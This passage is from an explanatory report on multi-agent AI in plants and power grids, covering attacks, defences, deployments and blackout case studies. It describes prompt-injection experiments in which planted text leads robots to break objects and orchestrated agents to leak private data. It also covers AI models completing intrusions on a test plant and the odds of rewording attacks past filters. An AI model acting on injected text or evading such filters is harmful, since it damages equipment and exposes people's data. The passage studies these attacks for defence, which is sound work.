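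Nagaraja and colleagues recommend putting agents that handle untrusted input at the end of the list. That may keep the other agents from being compromised, but the two-robot team achieved 80% of the attacker's goal whichever robot received the malicious text. The order changed which robot did the damage and how much of the real task the team still completed.

The samples are also very small. If something never happens in five runs, its true rate could still be as high as 45% (at the 95% confidence level). When Nagaraja and colleagues repeated the first condition in the table, the second robot acted on the text in three of five runs instead of all five. The experiment shows convincingly that false text can spread through a shared prompt, but its percentages are rough and come from one kitchen, one model and a system with no filters.

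A grid orchestrator could easily have the same weakness. If it pastes the reports of the forecasting, battery and switching agents into one prompt and asks for all the commands at once, a false instruction in a weather bulletin can lead it to operate a switch.

### An orchestrator that trusts its sub-agents

Giving each agent its own model does not remove the problem, because the agents still read each other's reports. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) studied an orchestrator with two sub-agents, one that searches a staff database and one that sends emails. The experiment involved data theft rather than machinery, but the path from a false record to an unauthorised action would be similar in a control room.

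The database had a public table and a private one with the employees' social security numbers. Its access control correctly kept ordinary users' requests from reaching the private table, so the attacker left text in the public table and waited for a user with full access to ask a harmless question. The database agent read the text, fetched the private numbers with that user's privileges and passed them to the orchestrator with a request to email them. The orchestrator then told the email agent to send them.

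Naik and colleagues ran this 3,000 times for each of five models, with ten attack texts in two versions, five user questions and three database sizes:

| Model used for all agents | User questions per leak, attacker knows the database layout | User questions per leak, attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
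| o4-mini | 500, or no leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

Hiding the layout helped only a little. The averages make the models look safer than they are, because they include attack texts that hardly ever worked. With the most effective text, GPT-4.1 leaked about once in 10 to 17 questions even when the attacker did not know the layout.

An attack that rarely succeeds is still a risk if the agents read the planted text often. Naik and colleagues point out that if one question in 500 causes a leak, a company where 100 people each ask one question a day would have a leak about every five days. An orchestrator that checks the maintenance log every few minutes would read a planted note hundreds of times a day, although the chances of success may not be independent when the same model rereads the note.

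The experiment with mixed models is the most informative about trust. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack when it filled all the roles. When it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini filled the roles below it, the team leaked once every 6 to 16 questions, hardly better than GPT-4.1 mini alone. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the attacker's text in its report, and the paraphrase no longer looked suspicious. With the roles reversed, leaks were rare or absent. The agent that first reads untrusted text therefore needs to be resistant, because a careful orchestrator that reads summaries can't compensate for one that isn't.

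Claude Sonnet 4 did not keep its clean record in every design either. Naik and colleagues removed the email agent and changed the attacker's aim to copying the private numbers into the public table. Under an orchestrator, Claude Sonnet 4 then leaked at rates between one in 500 and one in 78 questions. Naik and colleagues suspect that it had resisted the earlier attack because its training taught it to distrust unfamiliar email addresses. Putting an orchestrator above the database agent made the second attack succeed about three to five times as often with GPT-4.1, but no more often with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An operator therefore has to retest the whole team after changing it.

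### Training defenders against a learning attacker

In *Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, Alqithami (2024) trained a team of agents, called HAMARL, to defend a simulated factory with eight cells, each run by a PLC. One defender watches each cell and can raise an alarm, isolate the cell or repair it. A coordinator above them can cut off a whole section of the network. The attacker is also a learned agent, rewarded for taking over cells unnoticed. Both sides kept improving against each other for 1,000 rounds.

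| Defence | Average time to detection | F1 score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 87.4 | 0.42 | 17.6% |
| Learned defenders without a coordinator | 41.8 | 0.71 | 11.3% |
| HAMARL | 18.3 | 0.88 | 6.1% |

The F1 score combines the share of attacks that the system detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Alqithami gives no unit for the detection times, so only their ratios are meaningful.

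HAMARL clearly did best, but it's not obvious why. Alqithami does not say whether the defenders without a coordinator also trained against the learning attacker, and he did not test HAMARL without that training, so the gain could come from the coordinator, the training or both. He also names a single learned agent as a third baseline but reports no figures for it.

The scoring raises a further question for a real plant. A defender gains 1 point for a correct alarm, and loses 1 for a missed attack and 0.2 for a false alarm. If it thinks that an attack is under way with probability p, raising the alarm pays whenever

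p − 0.2(1 − p) > −p

which means p > 0.09. A defender that followed only this score would respond to anything with more than a 9% chance of being an attack. That is reasonable for an alarm, but isolating a cell stops production, and an attacker could learn to provoke isolations on purpose. The coordinator's score includes a small penalty for downtime, which may hold this back.

Alqithami also proves that, if the defenders' losses are large enough, the attacker cannot hold every cell all the time. The proof does not rule out an attacker permanently holding seven of the eight cells. The simulated attacker has only four kinds of action, so the results provide little evidence about how the defenders would fare against an intruder who did something else.

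### AI models against a test plant

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested intrusions on real industrial equipment. Its isolated laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices, including PLCs from several manufacturers, operator screens, a motor and a robotic arm, divided into the usual network zones. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the firm published preliminary findings on 6 October 2026 and used two advanced AI models, which it did not name. The models received the network boundaries and general directions, but no engineering documents or source code.

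The models achieved the objective in all eight scenarios. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the zone that controls the equipment in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols, as a skilled engineer could. The speed was new, because one run combined work that would normally take several specialists days.

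One supervisory gateway had open, authorised connections to 14 devices, including every PLC that the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could command the equipment and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. An orchestrator that sends setpoints to every device would have similar connections.

Firewalls, network segmentation and security software on individual computers slowed the models, blocked some actions or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start. But the models often found another method or route. Segmentation that delays an intruder by ten minutes is still useful if someone uses that time to respond.

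A person had to approve each exploit and each action with a physical effect, so the tests don't show a model causing physical damage entirely by itself. This requirement could have biased the results either way. Waiting for approval would slow a model down, but the reviewer may also have stopped clumsy actions that would have failed or set off an alarm. Help Net Security's account doesn't include a comparison with human attackers working under the same rules, or the number of runs behind the eight successes.

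Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in these findings. *Booz Allen Adds Vellox Ranger to AI Cyber Defense Suite* (Edwards, 2026) reported the launch of the firm's AI product for detecting intrusions about ten weeks before the findings. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* describes another of the firm's studies, which tested 18 models as attackers and claimed that the firm's countermeasures cut their success by more than 95%. Independent laboratories should repeat the tests before anyone relies on the exact times, though the firm's commercial interest is no reason to reject the results.

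Some supporting evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Help Net Security cites a May report by the industrial security firm Dragos about an intruder who used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management interface as a possible way to reach control equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached that equipment.

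On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use language models to automate stages of an intrusion. MeriTalk reports that CISA has responded to numerous incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but gives no number. CISA assesses that the programs use familiar methods and exploit familiar weaknesses, but work faster and against more targets. The agency recommends exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching them, using strong authentication and least privilege, and segmenting networks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) adds that CISA considers none of these measures sufficient alone.

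Speed is a particular problem for a plant. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems, quoted by Help Net Security, says an alarm may take seconds while the decision to shut down a production system takes an hour. An intruder who needs 16 minutes would finish long before that decision. Roth would remove unneeded services, connections and passwords to leave less to attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also suggests decoys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. A fake PLC that no legitimate program contacts could give an early warning and waste the intruder's time, particularly as these tools currently operate quickly rather than stealthily.

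### Which defences hold up against injection

An input filter is meant to detect malicious text before an agent reads it. In Rafy's grid experiment, such a filter still let through half of the unsafe commands. Naik and colleagues recommend a monitor at every step between agents but did not test one. Their mixed-model result suggests that a filter's position matters, because one between the database agent and the orchestrator would have received only the harmless-looking paraphrase.

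Filters also have to withstand repeated attempts. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attack texts, and the attacker can try 100 different ones, each with an independent 1% chance. At least one gets through with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

A filter's success rate on a fixed list of known attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work against an attacker who keeps rewording them.

Separating instructions from data is a more basic remedy, since prompt injection works by confusing the two. Putting them in different parts of a prompt achieves little by itself; the kitchen robots obeyed a well-disguised notice from either channel. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore tested a stronger separation, in which each robot had its own call to the language model, containing only that robot's observations. The robots still shared the planner, the verifier and the memory.

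With separate calls, when only the first of two robots received the safety notice, the second acted on it in none of five runs, compared with three of five under the shared call. The share of the attacker's goal that the team achieved fell from 90% to 50%, but no further, because the first robot still obeyed the notice in its own observations. When both robots received the notice, the second acted on it every time, so separate calls limit the spread of an attack between robots but don't stop a robot from obeying a notice it receives directly.

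Nagaraja and colleagues then attacked their own defence with 12 new texts meant to reach the second robot through the shared plan or the shared memory. The first seven corrupted the plan, but the robot ignored the false subtasks because they contradicted its original task, which it could still read. The next four got into the memory but didn't cause a harmful action. The twelfth presented the harmful act as a way to protect the food the robot was carrying, which made it consistent with the robot's task. In one of five further runs, the second robot finished its work and then broke the egg.

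One in five is a low rate, but a dozen handwritten attempts take an attacker very little effort. In four of the five runs, the second robot's written reasons repeated the false story while its actions still looked correct. A monitor that compared each agent's reasons with what it had observed might catch this early, but Nagaraja and colleagues only propose one. They also suggest ending an agent's run as soon as its task is complete. This would suit a switching agent with one job, but not a battery agent on permanent duty. Giving the robots separate memories would close the remaining path, but they could no longer coordinate by telling each other what they had found.

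Restricting tools works even when the attacker deceives the model. Across the kitchen experiments, almost every harmful action the model attempted succeeded, because breaking objects was a permitted command. A robot that only stores food does not need that command, and without it, the notice could at worst have delayed the robot. But the restriction has to cover every route to the same harm. In *OMNI-LEAK*, removing the email agent still left a database agent that could copy private data into a public table. Read-only access would have blocked that copy.

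The transformer's agents cannot give up all their dangerous tools, because relieving an overload requires the same battery and switches that could cause one. For those commands, the remaining protection is a check on the physical effect, which does not depend on how persuasive the text was. Attackers who know the design can still adapt, as Xia's attackers did to get past the gate that used independent meters. A limit in the PLC, based on the PLC's own wired sensor, would at least force the intruder to attack a second device.

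## Reports from plants and fleets run by several agents

Some working plants have agents in control, and their owners and suppliers have published some results, but none of the attack experiments took place in such a plant. The main example of these plants is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several learned controllers from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa run part of the process. Other products sold as industrial agents only monitor equipment and give advice.

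Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes three degrees of authority for AI in a plant:

| Authority | What the AI does | Equivalent for the battery in the overload example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous control | Sets the valve or other device itself | Sets the rate of discharge |
| Support for automated areas | Enters target values for existing controllers | Enters a target load, which the battery's controller tries to meet |
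| Support for people | Suggests target values to an operator | Suggests a target load and waits |

### Cleaning gas at Fadhili

Raw natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrosive. An acid gas removal unit takes both out. The gas rises through a tall column while a solution of amine, a chemical that binds the acid gases, runs down through it. The used solution then goes to a second column, where steam heats it until it releases the gases, and pumps return it to the first column.

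Pumping more solution cleans the gas more thoroughly but takes more electricity and steam. The right amount changes with the weather and the composition of the gas, so a cautious operator pumps somewhat more than needed. A controller that follows the conditions closely can pump less.

According to Yokogawa (2025), the agents control this unit directly. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, evaluated their reliability, and then connected them to CENTUM VP, its control system, so that the plant's existing safety functions still applied. Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases, adding sections of the unit until they controlled the core process. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* instead lists the three phases as the simulator, the gradual rollout and the connection to CENTUM VP. Yokogawa's version is more plausible,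 because the agents would normally need the control system to operate any valves. Engineer Live adds that the plant's interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed intact.

Yokogawa reports savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power. It also reports a more stable process and significantly less manual intervention. It described these results as initial and said a detailed evaluation was still under way.

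The percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the plant processed 10% less gas while the agents were running, it would have needed less steam anyway, and Yokogawa does not state whether it corrected for this. "Amine usage" could mean the amount the pumps circulate or the amount Aramco buys to replace losses. Running the unit with and without the agents in alternate weeks, at similar loads, would show their effect much more clearly.

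Yokogawa calls the agents "coordinated" but does not explain how. Suppose one agent controls the flow of solution and another the steam. Each could make a small cut that is safe on its own, but the two together might leave too much hydrogen sulphide in the gas. Engineers might have given one agent authority over the other, trained both on a shared score, or assigned each a section of the plant that barely affects the rest, and these designs would fail in different ways.

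### How the controllers learn

The agents use Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. It addresses two difficulties in learning to run a plant, the large number of valves and the cost of each trial.

If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and ten valves have almost 10 million. The "factorial" part of the method evaluates the moves of each valve separately for the current sensor readings, so ten valves need only 50 values. The "kernel" part estimates the value of a new situation from similar ones in the training data. "Dynamic policy programming" limits how far each round of learning can change the control rule, which keeps a few misleading trials from ruining it.

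The algorithm needs only about 30 learning trials on a simulator, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) notes that such controllers also need very little computation once trained.

Takamitsu Matsubara, who worked on the algorithm at Nara, considers the design of the score the key to the method. A controller rewarded only for saving steam would save it even when that harmed the product. Engineers have to combine purity, liquid levels and energy use into a single score, and decide how much of one to give up for another.

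The simulator matters just as much. Yokogawa built the one for its first chemical-plant trial from the plant's design information. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes software that learns a simulator from two years of process records. This could save a lot of engineering work, but the records cover only what the operators did in those years. If they never let the steam fall below a certain flow, the simulator's predictions below that flow are extrapolated, and a controller optimizing for savings is likely to move into that range.

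### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Much more information is public about that chemical-plant trial, which took place at a site in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Staff had tried and failed to automate two of its valves with conventional control, partly because rain and snow disturbed the process, so operators set both valves by hand, day and night.

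Yokogawa and JSR gave the controller authority in steps. They ran it on past data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They then gave it live data, and experienced operators judged its instructions. The operators entered the proposed valve settings themselves at this stage, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The controller began moving the valves only after that, with the existing interlocks in place and a planned response in case it malfunctioned.

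The controller ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022, and resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it caused no problems, coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40ºC over the year, and cut the steam used to keep the liquid at the right level by 40% compared with manual control. ENEOS Materials then adopted the controller permanently.

The press releases leave out that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant's staff, who reported this, were not worried, since they could switch the AI off and return to normal operation. For these valves, normal operation had meant an operator adjusting them by hand, so the fallback will work only as long as somebody on each shift can still do that well.

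Yokogawa's accounts conflict on whether the control model changed after the shutdown. In its 2023 release, Yokogawa claims that the same model remained in use after modifications to the plant, and Matsubara cites this as a sign of robustness. But in *"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa reports that a new version with higher stability started in April 2022, after the shutdown. The old model may have worked and the engineers may just have improved it, but then most of the year's record comes from the new version and provides little evidence of how well the old one would have handled the modifications.

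A year without problems is good evidence that the controller works in ordinary conditions. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, as is a perfect record in simulation. A controller that fails at random, on average three times a year, would still have a 5% chance of a year without failures.

The Yokkaichi case also involved a single control model, which operated two valves. It is evidence that a learned controller can run real equipment, but not that several can do so together. The main evidence for that comes from Fadhili, about which less information is public.

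### What an outside engineer would need to know

Yokogawa has not published how many agents run at Fadhili or how often they issue commands. Without those figures and the strength of each agent's corrections, outsiders cannot check whether the combined corrections stay within the delay limit. Yokogawa says manual interventions fell significantly but gives no rate. That could mean a fall from 100 a week to 20 or from 5 to 1, which would leave the operators with very different jobs. It would also help to know whether they stepped in for routine reasons, such as correcting a slow drift, or to stop dangerous commands.

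Vendors and owners choose what to publish. A company whose trial failed has little reason to announce it, so the published cases probably look better than the average attempt. Wide coverage in the trade press adds little independent evidence. For example, Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

Some of the coverage also drops important qualifications. Yokogawa claims that its controllers can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", but Engineer Live's article omits that limit and says they can adapt to scenarios outside their training. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) says that the agent connects through OPC, a common standard for exchanging industrial data, with minimal cybersecurity concerns. But attackers have reason to target any connection that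 can change a valve setting, as the gateway in Booz Allen's test plant showed.

In November 2026, a year after the Fadhili announcement, a Yokogawa executive told the Emirates News Agency (WAM) that demand for autonomous operations was strong and that human expertise remained essential. WAM's report of the interview, *ADIPEC 2026* (2026), contains no new results from the plant.

### Advice, approval and action

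Most of the newer products do not control equipment themselves. In July 2026, Emerson (2026) announced five agents for its Ovation control system, which runs power and water plants, with a launch planned for the autumn. When an automatic sequence stalls, such as the start-up of a steam turbine, one agent finds the condition holding it up. Others rank alarms, predict equipment failures, trace the causes of problems and look for badly tuned control loops. The last could detect two controllers that keep overcorrecting each other, but an engineer would have to fix them.

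Emerson's agents act only with human approval. The company has so far reported individual successes, such as a diagnosis that took seconds when staff would previously have needed hours, but not how often the agents were wrong. A wrong recommendation can do harm even if the agent controls nothing, because an operator facing hundreds of alarms may never look at one that the agent ranked near the bottom.

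Emerson (2026) also announced in December that its AVA platform can orchestrate tasks at a user's direction. The tasks are in software for simulating processes and planning refinery production, so AVA's answers still affect the plant only when people act on them.

Schneider Electric (2026) describes broader authority for the agents it introduced with NVIDIA and the computer company HPE in October 2026. The monitoring agent "recommends or initiates corrective actions", the security agent can carry out its response to an intrusion, and the energy agent can make its own adjustments. An agent that initiates an action may change the process before anyone has read its reasons. For example, if the security agent wrongly flags a PLC as compromised and disconnects it from the network, operators could be unable to monitor that equipment when they need to.

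Schneider Electric promises that customers will keep full control of critical operations, but does not specify which actions need approval or which devices the agents can reach. Chemical Processing also reports that the agents can initiate actions, but does not give these details either. The agents are also meant to verify that each action had the intended physical effect, which is sensible if the measurement comes from a device other than the one they just commanded.

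The announcement gives CMPC Chile, a pulp and paper producer, as an example of practical use. CMPC has used Schneider Electric's monitoring system for three years to check the health of its control systems, servers and network switches, but the agents are still a future step. CMPC's Matías Jory expects them to help specialists investigate faults faster while people remain in control of critical decisions, which is closer to Emerson's arrangement than to an agent that acts alone.

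### How far companies have got

TechTarget argues that agents in industry currently coordinate work more than they control machines, for example by checking whether a spare part is in stock or choosing a technician for a repair. This description fits the language-model products but not the learned controllers at Fadhili and Yokkaichi. One likely reason for the difference is that a learned controller is easier to test for a narrow job. Engineers can run it on last year's data and compare its settings for two valves with the ones operators chose, whereas a language-model agent can produce almost any instruction.

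TechTarget supports its argument with an unnamed 2026 study, probably *Agentic AI in Industry* by Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026). They interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about using AI to develop software, so their findings apply to plant control only by analogy. They placed each company on a six-level scale, from personal use of AI tools (level 0) to agents that monitor and repair software by themselves (level 5).

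Seven companies had reached level 1, where the employer provides AI assistants. Four were at level 2, with agents for limited tasks such as code review, and one was at level 3, with several agents that divide up a job. None had gone beyond level 3 in production. The interviewees were recruited through professional networks that favoured people familiar with AI, so companies in general may be further behind.

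Four companies had built more capable agents than they were willing to use in production. At one, which works under safety regulations, a team of agents broke malfunction scenarios into parts and assessed how severe each would be. To use the tool for safety-related work, the company had to document limits on its behaviour, which it could not do for a system whose answers vary. Better models may not solve this, because the company would still have to show where they fail. Another company needed old model versions to stay available so that it could reproduce earlier results. A plant operator would have the same need after an accident, but its supplier might already have withdrawn the model.

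Most of the agents in production worked on code, which engineers can compile and test. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that people still had to judge whether the code did what its users wanted, and that this review becomes a bottleneck as agents produce more. Engineers can also test a switching plan with a power-flow calculation, but they have no such quick test for a theory about why a pump is vibrating.

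Agents do not always save engineers time. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), programmers of industrial robots finished their tasks no faster with an agent than without AI, and their programs worked no better. Experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots for using the agent successfully.

### Inspection robots with a central dispatcher

Robot fleets raise the question of authority in another form, since a dispatcher can control every robot without controlling the plant around them. Yokogawa is connecting its fleet software to the four-legged inspection robots of ANYbotics, as Offshore's *Yokogawa and ANYbotics partner to advance autonomous inspection robots* reports. In normal operation, a mission would run like this:

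1. An instrument in the plant raises an alarm.
2. A server connected to the control system receives it and requests an inspection.
3. The fleet software, which manages robots from different manufacturers, plans the mission and dispatches a robot.
4. The robot inspects the equipment and returns its data, which the server can pass on to the plant's records and maintenance software.

The companies have completed several trials with customers on land, and were still discussing the scope and schedule of an offshore trial when Offshore asked. They have not published how many missions the robots completed, how often a person had to rescue one, or how the dispatcher handles more simultaneous alarms than there are free robots.

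Sending a robot to look at a pump carries little risk to the process. Yokogawa is also exploring a riskier task: having robots confirm that workers have isolated and locked equipment before maintenance. The confirmation would go into the work permit system. If a robot misread a valve's position, a technician could open a pipe that was still under pressure, even though neither the robot nor the dispatcher had changed anything in the plant.

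## Accidents and outages involving coordinated automation

Companies can keep disappointing trials private, but large accidents such as blackouts and warehouse fires lead to investigation reports, or at least a statement from the operator, that describe how coordination fails on real equipment. Four of the five incidents covered here were physical and involved control-room software, protective relays, warehouse robots and driverless cars, but no teams of language-model agents. The fifth, at OpenAI in July 2026, involved a large group of such agents but no physical process.

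### Ohio, 2003: a control room without alarms

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some of them for four days. The blackout began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. A regional coordinator, MISO, monitored FirstEnergy and 36 other control areas much as an orchestrator monitors its agents, but it had limited authority over those areas. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how both organisations lost essential software that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

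MISO's state estimator normally ran every five minutes. At 12:15 it stopped giving good results because nobody had yet linked it to the status of one line. An analyst switched off the automatic runs, corrected the status by hand and had good results by 13:07. He then went to lunch without switching the automatic runs back on, and nobody noticed until about 14:40. By then another line had disconnected in a third company's territory, but the estimator still counted it as connected, so its model did not match the measurements. When an engineer suspected the line, a MISO operator mistakenly replied that it was in service, and only a phone call to the neighbouring coordinator settled the question. The estimator was back in normal operation at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

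At FirstEnergy, the alarm program froze shortly after 14:14, and no other alarm signaled the failure. When the main server failed at 14:41, a backup took over the frozen program and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the IT staff, who restarted the main server, saw that every program was running and considered the problem solved. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, and first heard about the missing alarms from an operator at 15:42.

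At 14:32, the neighbouring utility AEP phoned FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. All three were loaded below their emergency ratings, at 44%, 88% and 93%, so they would have stayed in service if FirstEnergy had trimmed the trees. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

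The neighbours also worked from old or conflicting information. At 15:35, AEP asked a coordinator to reduce the load on one line, without knowing that another had disconnected three minutes earlier. The first line failed while they were still discussing what to do. FirstEnergy used an emergency limit of 1,310 MVA (a measure of power similar to MW) for a third line, Sammis–Star, while the other organisations used 1,076 MVA. At a load of 1,200 MVA, FirstEnergy would have considered the line safe, while the others would have considered it overloaded.

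The investigators concluded from simulations that cutting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout if done before the Sammis–Star line disconnected at 16:05:57. The 1,500 MW was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load. But FirstEnergy had no automatic system there to cut load when the voltage fell, and its operators did not know they needed to act.

Within about seven minutes of the loss of the Sammis–Star line, more than 500 generating units had shut down. Many protective relays spread the blackout because they could not distinguish heavy flows at low voltage from a short circuit. Each relay disconnected its own line, as designed, which sent the power through other lines. Relays on a few long lines helped stop the blackout by reacting early and separating the collapsing area from the rest of the grid, without any action by operators. Others disconnected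 generators before they were damaged, so operators could use them to restore power.

FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. An orchestrator that relies on its agents to report problems would miss a problem in the same way if the reporting agent froze. A common precaution is a heartbeat, a message that a program sends at fixed intervals so that a missing message signals a failure. Software agents could exchange line statuses faster than people can by phone, but that would not have helped MISO's estimator, because nobody had connected it to the data it needed.

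### Spain and Portugal, 2025: generators that did not respond to voltage

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. It was the first European blackout in which excessive voltage drove the collapse. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its conclusions appear in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation to the press:

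| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 10:30 | The voltage begins to vary significantly |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

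Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines tend to raise it. Many Spanish solar and wind plants operated with a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 units if it cut its output to 50 MW, and the voltage would rise. Unlike a plant that controls voltage, it would not absorb more reactive power to counter the rise.

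When the voltage rose too far, protective equipment disconnected generators. Those generators then stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. In some cases the protection settings did not match the requirements. Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on its main grid, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin between normal operating voltages and those that triggered disconnection.

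Conventional power stations did not make up for this. They were supposed to follow a reactive power reference at least 75% of the time, but some fell short. The rules did not specify how quickly they should react, and missing the target cost them nothing.

Earlier measures to calm power swings had also made the voltage problem worse. Late that morning, power had begun to swing back and forth across the European grid. The Spanish and French operators calmed the swings with agreed measures that also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage had at times been low during the swings, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

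Automatic load shedding started but could not stop the collapse. It is designed for a grid with too little generation, where disconnecting customers restores the balance. Here, disconnecting customers also reduced the load on the lines, which would tend to raise the voltage further.

The two correct agents at the transformer also did harm only in combination. But they corrected too much, whereas many Spanish plants did not correct the voltage at all and then disconnected to protect themselves, which harmed the grid. An orchestrator might have used the two hours before the collapse to reconnect reactors or change the plants' settings. Spain and Portugal were cut off 24 seconds after the generators began to disconnect, barely longer than the 23 seconds that the slower language-model agent in the mobile-network simulation needed for a single decision.

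The panel recommends better voltage control by generators, suitable protection settings and defence plans that can handle fast voltage changes. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) says the technology for these remedies already exists. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

### Erith, 2021: a collision among warehouse robots

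At the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, robots travel over a grid and lift groceries out of the storage below. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided and started a fire, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021).

About 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived, and nobody reported any injuries. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that the call came at 12:42 and that crews had the fire under control at 02:17 the next morning. Crews needed 15 engines and about 100 firefighters because the fire was deep inside the structure. Ocado attributes the limited damage, less than 1% of the grid, to fire protection that it had mostly added after a safety review in 2019. The warehouse was operating again on 18 July.

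CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* reports that the site handled up to 150,000 orders a week and that Ocado had to cancel thousands of them. It also reports that an electrical fault led to the total loss of the company's Andover warehouse in 2019. The contrast between the two fires suggests that the new protection worked, although they started differently and in different buildings.

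The cause is less certain than Ocado's statement implies. Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) mentions reports of two robots colliding but notes that the fire brigade still considered the cause unclear then. Even if a collision did start the fire, any comparison with AI agents depends on why the robots collided. Coordination failed if the fleet software sent the robots to the same place, but if a wheel broke or a robot lost its connection, the plan may have been correct until then.

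The case is more informative about containment. Stopping every robot would have prevented further collisions but would not have put out the fire. Sprinklers and fire barriers do not depend on the fleet software, so they can work even if it has failed. A transformer's relay has the same advantage over any action by the orchestrator.

### San Francisco, 2025: too many requests for human help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights on major streets. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

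Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Future Transport-News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage* reports that the confirmation checks dated from an earlier stage of the service and had worked well in smaller outages.

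A simple calculation shows how quickly this kind of help can run out. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and ten human assistants, who can together answer 20 requests a minute. Normally each car asks for help once in every 100 minutes of driving, which makes 10 requests a minute, so the assistants have twice the capacity they need. In a power cut, each car asks once every 20 minutes. If all 1,000 cars kept driving, they would send 50 requests a minute. But a car that is waiting sends no new requests, so the backlog grows only until the number of cars still driving, D, satisfies

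D / 20 = 20

which gives D = 400. The other 600 cars are standing still, and each request takes about 600 / 20 = 30 minutes. A fivefold rise in requests has stopped more than half the fleet, although every car follows its instructions correctly.

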